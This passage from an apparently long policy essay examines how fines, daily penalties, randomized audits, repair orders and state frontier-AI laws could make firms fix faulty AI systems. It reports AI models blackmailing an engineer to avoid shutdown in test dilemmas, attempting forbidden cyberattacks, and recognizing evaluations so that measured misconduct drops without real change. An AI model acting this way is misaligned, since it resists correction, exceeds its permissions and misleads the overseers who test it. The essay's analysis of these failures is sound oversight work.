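This restricted who could use the chatbots but didn't fix them, so adults could go on using the same ones, as could any teenager who got past the age check. It was probably less expensive than rebuilding the product. Of the company's more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million belong to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The company limited about a tenth of its American accounts, though young people may have used theirs more than most, and some probably gave a false age. By the time it set the limit, the company also faced other suits, press coverage and proposed laws, so it isn't clear how much the first suit contributed.

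The limits may not last. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and two days later a coalition of states warned the court about the company's safety and privacy problems (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states call the limits incomplete and point out that nothing compels a buyer to keep them. On November 24, 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to auction the platform and its users' private chats on December 1.

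Another fine would do little to deter a bankrupt firm, so raising F would no longer help much. Conditions on the sale could still bind the buyer. The dispute also shows that keeping records can put privacy at risk. Old chats are the best evidence of what a chatbot told people, but they contain far more private information than a file of test scores, and a company in trouble may try to sell them.

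### Repairs that fix only the test

The hypothetical employer could deliberately fix only the cases that testers used, and the developer of a large AI model can do the same by accident.

Some of Anthropic's models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant did not misbehave. The rate of misconduct, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

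Examples in which the assistant also explained its values worked much better, cutting the rate to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1 percent. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, even though the repair would have looked successful to anyone who re-tested the model on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little of the misconduct and makes the rest harder to detect.

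The same thing seems to have happened in a released product. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the company's next models.

Other training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations were nothing like the test, because the user had to decide what to do. Yet this training reduced misconduct on the dilemmas just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about the company's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

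Repairs that generalize are therefore possible, at least on the older models in these experiments, but they are not yet reliable. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". The admission deserves some weight because Lindsey works at Anthropic, which has an interest in its training looking effective.

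A developer that retrains a model may not know whether it has removed a fault or only taught the model to handle one kind of test, so it can sincerely tell a court that the repair worked even if it didn't. Employers can also fix only the step that was tested, as the French estate agencies may have done, but an employer that replaces a bad hiring test knows what it has changed. To check a repair to a model, an inspector needs cases that the developer has never seen, including some that look quite different from the original fault.

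### When a system can recognize the test

Covert tests of employers worked because recruiters could not tell invented applicants from real ones. Some AI models can now detect, at least some of the time, that they are being tested.

To follow up on AISI's incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to carry out a forbidden attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Two later Anthropic models did much better: Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's newer models were also far more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's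 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model that recognizes tests could mislead an inspector about whether a fault has been fixed. Suppose the model misbehaves in 20 percent of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 10 percent of tests, the inspector measures a fault rate of 18 percent. The developer then releases an update that leaves the fault unchanged but enables the model to recognize 90 percent of tests. The measured rate falls to 2 percent, even though users are no safer.

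The opposite error is also possible, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may break rules thinking that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its results were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent rate of attempted attacks hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such misconduct as important evidence. This seems right, since Mythos 5 had described its real targets as part of the exercise.

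Correcting a model's test results requires knowing how its suspicion of being tested changed its behavior, as well as how often it was suspicious. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked this suspicion to something the model did in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for not reporting how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

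An inspector could count only the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. But Lindsey expects models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make the absence of such signs weaker evidence that the model suspected nothing. Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly, though an outside inspector could not do this without the company's help.

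A model's suspicion that it is being tested would do no harm if the model could not tell tests from ordinary use and behaved well whenever it might be in a test. The warned French agencies may have reacted in a similar way, by taking more care with all their email. Checking whether a model does this requires comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, and the records of ordinary use usually belong to the developer.

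## Which liability and audit rules would make a costly repair worth doing?

An inspector who has a developer's records still can't get a fault repaired if it is cheaper for the developer to leave it. Lawmakers can change that by deciding what the sanction is, who pays it, who tests the system, and what must happen after a bad test result.

### Four sanctions and one repair

Suppose a court finds that the hypothetical employer's screener unlawfully marks down women. The screener has four years of use left and saves $2.5 million a year. Repairing it would cost $8 million and take six months. The table shows what each choice would cost the employer from the day of the ruling, in millions of dollars. It leaves out the $20 million fine, which the employer owes whatever it chooses.

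| Sanction | Keep the fault | Repair | Withdraw the screener | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum fine | 0 | 8 | 10 | Keep the fault |
| $10,000 a day until an inspector verifies the repair | 14.6 | 9.25 | 10 | Repair |
| Suspension until an inspector verifies the repair | Not allowed | 9.25 | 10 | Repair |
| Deletion of the model | Not allowed | 15, for a new model | 10 | Withdraw |

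At this stage, the lump sum gives the firm no reason to make the repair, assuming it settles every claim. The threat of a fine can still motivate a repair beforehand, but if the yearly chance of liability is 5 percent, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make an $8 million repair worthwhile. A fine that size could bankrupt a smaller firm, and courts sometimes get the facts wrong.

The daily penalty changes the employer's choice because it grows until the fault is gone. Running the screener during the six-month repair would cost $1.8 million in penalties, so the employer would switch it off and lose $1.25 million in savings instead. If the penalty were below about $6,300 a day, the employer would pay it and keep the fault. A daily penalty also gives the employer a reason to call the inspector, whereas a penalty for each violation an inspector finds makes it hope to escape inspection.

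If the inspector is slow, an employer that has already repaired its system keeps paying $10,000 a day. A careless inspector may approve a superficial fix. A court could pause the daily charge when the employer applies for inspection, and bill the employer for the waiting time if the repair fails.

A court that suspends a system doesn't have to guess the right daily penalty. But the employer will repair the tool only if withdrawing it would cost more. If the screener saved $2 million a year, withdrawing it would cost $8 million and repairing it $9 million, so the employer would give it up. Suspension also takes the system away from people it serves well. A judge may hesitate to switch off a chatbot that millions of people use, and a developer that expects this has little reason to fear suspension.

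An employer can't repair a model it has been made to delete. If a new model costs $15 million, the employer goes back to reading résumés by hand. The threat of deletion adds only about $1 million to the expected penalty when the yearly chance of liability is 5 percent. Deletion makes more sense when the firm had no right to its training data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos, because it had misled users about how it used the photos.

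If a firm knows how to fix a fault, the best sanction is probably a daily penalty, with suspension if the firm misses a deadline. No experiment has compared these sanctions, so this recommendation rests mainly on arithmetic. It is consistent, though, with the finding that sued companies improved after court-ordered policy changes but not after expensive payouts.

### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

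In the earlier example, 1,000 employers used one faulty screener and expected to pay a total of $20 million in penalties, but only the developer could make the $8 million repair. The developer will repair the screener if the law shifts more than 40 percent of those penalties to it. With an even split, the developer expects to pay $10 million, so it makes the repair. Each employer still expects to pay $10,000, which gives it some reason to check how it uses the scores.

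A fixed split is crude, because a $12 million repair would be worth doing only for a firm whose share of the liability was above 60 percent. It seems better to make each firm fully liable for what it controls. The developer would be liable for the model, and the employer for the cutoff it sets and for continuing to use a tool after learning that it was faulty.

That division doesn't work when two vendors' products discriminate only when used together. Courts could then hold every firm in the chain liable for the whole harm and let the firms settle the shares among themselves. This would also protect victims when the developer is bankrupt. But plaintiffs would pursue the richest firm, which may have contributed least to the fault.

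### Does insurance help?

Insurance weakens an employer's incentive to repair its screener if the premium doesn't depend on whether the screener is faulty. If the policy covers the whole $20 million sanction and costs the same as everyone else's, the employer saves nothing by making the repair.

An insurer that tests its customers' software could strengthen the incentive. At a 15 percent yearly chance of liability, four years of coverage for the faulty screener should cost about $12 million. If the insurer charged almost nothing to cover a repaired one, the employer would pay $8 million for the repair to save $12 million in premiums. But an insurer has no reason to charge more than the penalty it expects the law to impose, so at a 5 percent yearly chance it would charge only about $4 million, and the employer would pay the premium rather than repair the screener.

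Insurers aim to reduce payouts, not to make hiring fairer. If an anti-discrimination policy and a training course are enough to persuade judges that an employer complied with the law, an insurer may ask for those without asking the employer to fix its AI hiring screener.

Insurance is most useful when a developer is too small to pay for the harm it could do. Lawmakers could require such a developer to carry insurance that compensates victims, but forbid it to insure against the daily penalty. Victims would then get paid, and the developer would still have to pay for delays out of its own funds.

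### Who picks the auditor?

All these sanctions depend on someone measuring the fault honestly. An auditor hired by a firm has an incentive to please it. The best evidence on how to remove that incentive comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit based on three visits by a private auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost about $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

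Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly put about half under new rules for two years. The regulator's new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
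- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors also reported 73 percent of their readings as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

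Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules overstated the share of readings within the limits by about 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that overstatement by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the rules and not from finding more honest auditors.

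About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. This estimate is less certain than the one for honesty. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, and nearly all of the drop in pollution was in water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but Duflo and colleagues found no clear change in air pollution.

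The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. This seems to be because the regulator was much more likely to respond severely to extreme violations. When inspectors found a plant at between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For plants above ten times the limit, more than 70 percent of responses were. Honest audits therefore changed behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

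The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The bonuses may have contributed, because reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules just as the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the result was obvious because the old system was "a very bad, even disingenuous, baseline". This is a fair complaint about the size of the effect but a less persuasive reason to ignore the study, because firms choose and pay their auditors in most industries. The blogger also concedes that the study helped the regulator overcome internal resistance. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors randomly across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee.

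Audits of hiring software have some of the same weaknesses. New York employers hire their own bias auditors, and the four-fifths rule, like Gujarat's pollution limits, sets a threshold that auditors could falsely report as met. A researcher could look for false reports by checking whether suspiciously many published ratios fall just above 0.8.

Some parts of the reform would be harder to copy for AI:

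- Gujarat's auditors and engineers measured the same chemicals with the same equipment, but experts still disagree about how to measure many AI faults.
- There were dozens of certified audit firms in Gujarat. Few organizations can test the largest AI models, and some of them depend on developers for work or access.
- A pollution auditor can learn a plant's layout in a day, while a model auditor may need months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about a client.
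- Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the study. New York City's audit law attaches no penalty to a bad result.

Honest auditing also didn't get more plants to submit reports. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the plants under the new rules submitted none, roughly the same as before. An AI audit law would need a separate way to find firms that don't report.

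### Protecting firms that test themselves

Outside auditors can't look at everything, so some laws try to make it safer for firms to look for their own faults. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, has had a self-test privilege since 1996. A lender might test itself by sending matched applicants to its own branches to see whether staff treat them differently. If the test suggests a likely violation, the lender can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs only if it looks for the cause and corrects both the practice and its effects.

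The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, not studies of a lender's existing loan files. Sending invented applications through a lending model might qualify, but counting how many real applicants the model approved would not.

Under Massachusetts's equal pay law, an employer has a complete defense against a pay claim if it reviewed its pay in good faith during the three years before the suit and can show reasonable progress toward closing any unlawful gaps between men and women. The review must also be reasonable in detail and scope. If it isn't, the employer loses the defense but can still avoid double damages.

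Both laws are right to require action, because secret testing alone may not make a repair worth doing. If the hypothetical employer could test its screener in complete secrecy, its yearly chance of liability would stay at 5 percent whatever it found. It would leave the fault alone, because $4 million in expected penalties is still less than an $8 million repair. The attorney-client privilege that protects Workday's bias tests has the same weakness, because Workday can keep the privilege without repairing anything.

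Shielding an employer's test results on the condition that it fixes the problem works well when the repair is cheap. Suppose an employer expects to pay $4 million if it doesn't test. A repair would cost $2 million, but the test results would also expose the employer to $3 million in expected claims from women it has already rejected. Testing and repairing would therefore cost $5 million, so the employer would rather not test. If the law shields the results, testing and repairing costs only $2 million.

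Even full protection would not help with the $8 million repair. The employer would have to spend $8 million to avoid $4 million in expected penalties, so it still wouldn't look for the problem. Lawmakers would have to raise the expected penalty for not testing, either by requiring a test or by having outsiders test often enough to push the yearly chance of liability above 10 percent.

Firms can also abuse these protections. An employer could commission an easy test every three years, make a little progress and use the test to defeat claims from people it is still underpaying. A safer law would protect the firm's report but let plaintiffs obtain the raw data, require an outsider to approve the test's design, and end the protection if the firm misses the repair deadline.

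### What should follow a bad result?

Meta's housing settlement had numerical targets, but it also had a fixed end date. An order for the invented employer could go further.

The repair order should set a target that measures the fault itself. If the screener marks down graduates of women's colleges, an inspector could run 2,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in such details through it and require the average difference in score to be close to zero. A target for the share of women hired would be easier to check but could tempt managers to choose people by sex, which Title VII forbids. The order should also set a minimum for how many qualified applicants pass, so that the employer can't close the gap by rejecting more men.

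The employer would have a six-month deadline to fix the fault before the daily penalty began. A deadline works badly if nobody knows how to remove the fault, as may be true of some faults in large AI models. A firm under pressure may then train its system to pass the test without fixing the fault. Until someone finds a real repair, the court could restrict the system to uses where the fault does little harm.

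The inspector would re-test the system on dates the employer can't predict, with cases the employer has never seen. Gujarat's engineers made unannounced visits, and the auditors knew that one reading in five would be checked. But random audits of federal contractors between 2000 and 2014 made no measurable difference, so re-tests probably need to carry a serious penalty for failure.

The order's end date could depend on results, with the order ending only after the screener passes four re-tests in a row, about six months apart. If the tests are independent and a faulty screener has a 30 percent chance of passing each one, it has a 0.8 percent chance of passing all four. A sound screener that passes each test 95 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of finishing in two years. Testing for that long also seems wise because the effect of the French warning letters had faded by fifteen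 months.

### What the law asks of the largest AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The laws are very similar apart from Illinois's rules on audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

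The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A biased résumé screener or a chatbot that gives one person a dangerous drug dose would fall outside this definition.

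From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to get an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. New York considered an audit requirement but left it out of the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

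Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's plants used to do. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

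The audit also covers the developer's compliance, not the model's behavior. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially followed the rules, explain any serious departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to re-test the model. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may black out trade secrets and security details.

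The table compares the three laws on the points that matter most for a repair.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2028 | None | None |
| Most a first violation can cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Most a later violation can cost | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Daily penalty | $1,000, for missing or false filings | $1,000, for missing filings | None |
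| Numerical target for the model | None | None | None |
| Express duty to repair | None | None | None |

The rule closest to a duty to repair is that a developer must follow its own framework. If the developer promises in the framework to fix a certain kind of fault before release, breaking that promise is a violation. But the developer decides what to promise. In Illinois it can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

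The fines are too low to make up for this. Suppose a large developer would have to spend $8 million on a repair to keep a promise in its framework, and Illinois could fine it once a year. Fines over four successive years would total at most $10 million, so the repair would save the developer money only if it expected to be fined nearly every year. A repair to a frontier model could easily cost far more.

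The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for each later one, but the legislature then cut both limits by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the original limits, a single fine could have cost more than the $8 million repair.

Private suits can't fill the gap under these acts. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar them, and California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties. Victims can still sue under other laws, but Illinois exempts incident reports from public records requests, so they may not learn what was reported. Employees may be a better source of information. Illinois requires large developers to let staff who work on these risks report problems anonymously inside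 the company, and it protects those who go to the attorney general.

The laws are still useful because they make developers write down what they will do, and they give officials early notice of serious incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes its aim as creating "more transparency". A later law could add targets and re-tests to the same reports.

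At the federal level, the FTC is using older powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In each 50-page subpoena, the agency asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

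An investigation doesn't oblige a company to repair anything, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. But it can obtain an order that requires specific changes. If the company breaks the order, a court can fine it more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. At $50,000 a day, a company that ignored an order to repair a fault would owe $8 million after 160 days.

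This is the closest current federal law comes to the daily penalty in the first table. Its weakness is that the FTC chooses which companies to pursue. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. A future administration could also drop the investigation as easily as this one began it. For now, Anthropic says the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.
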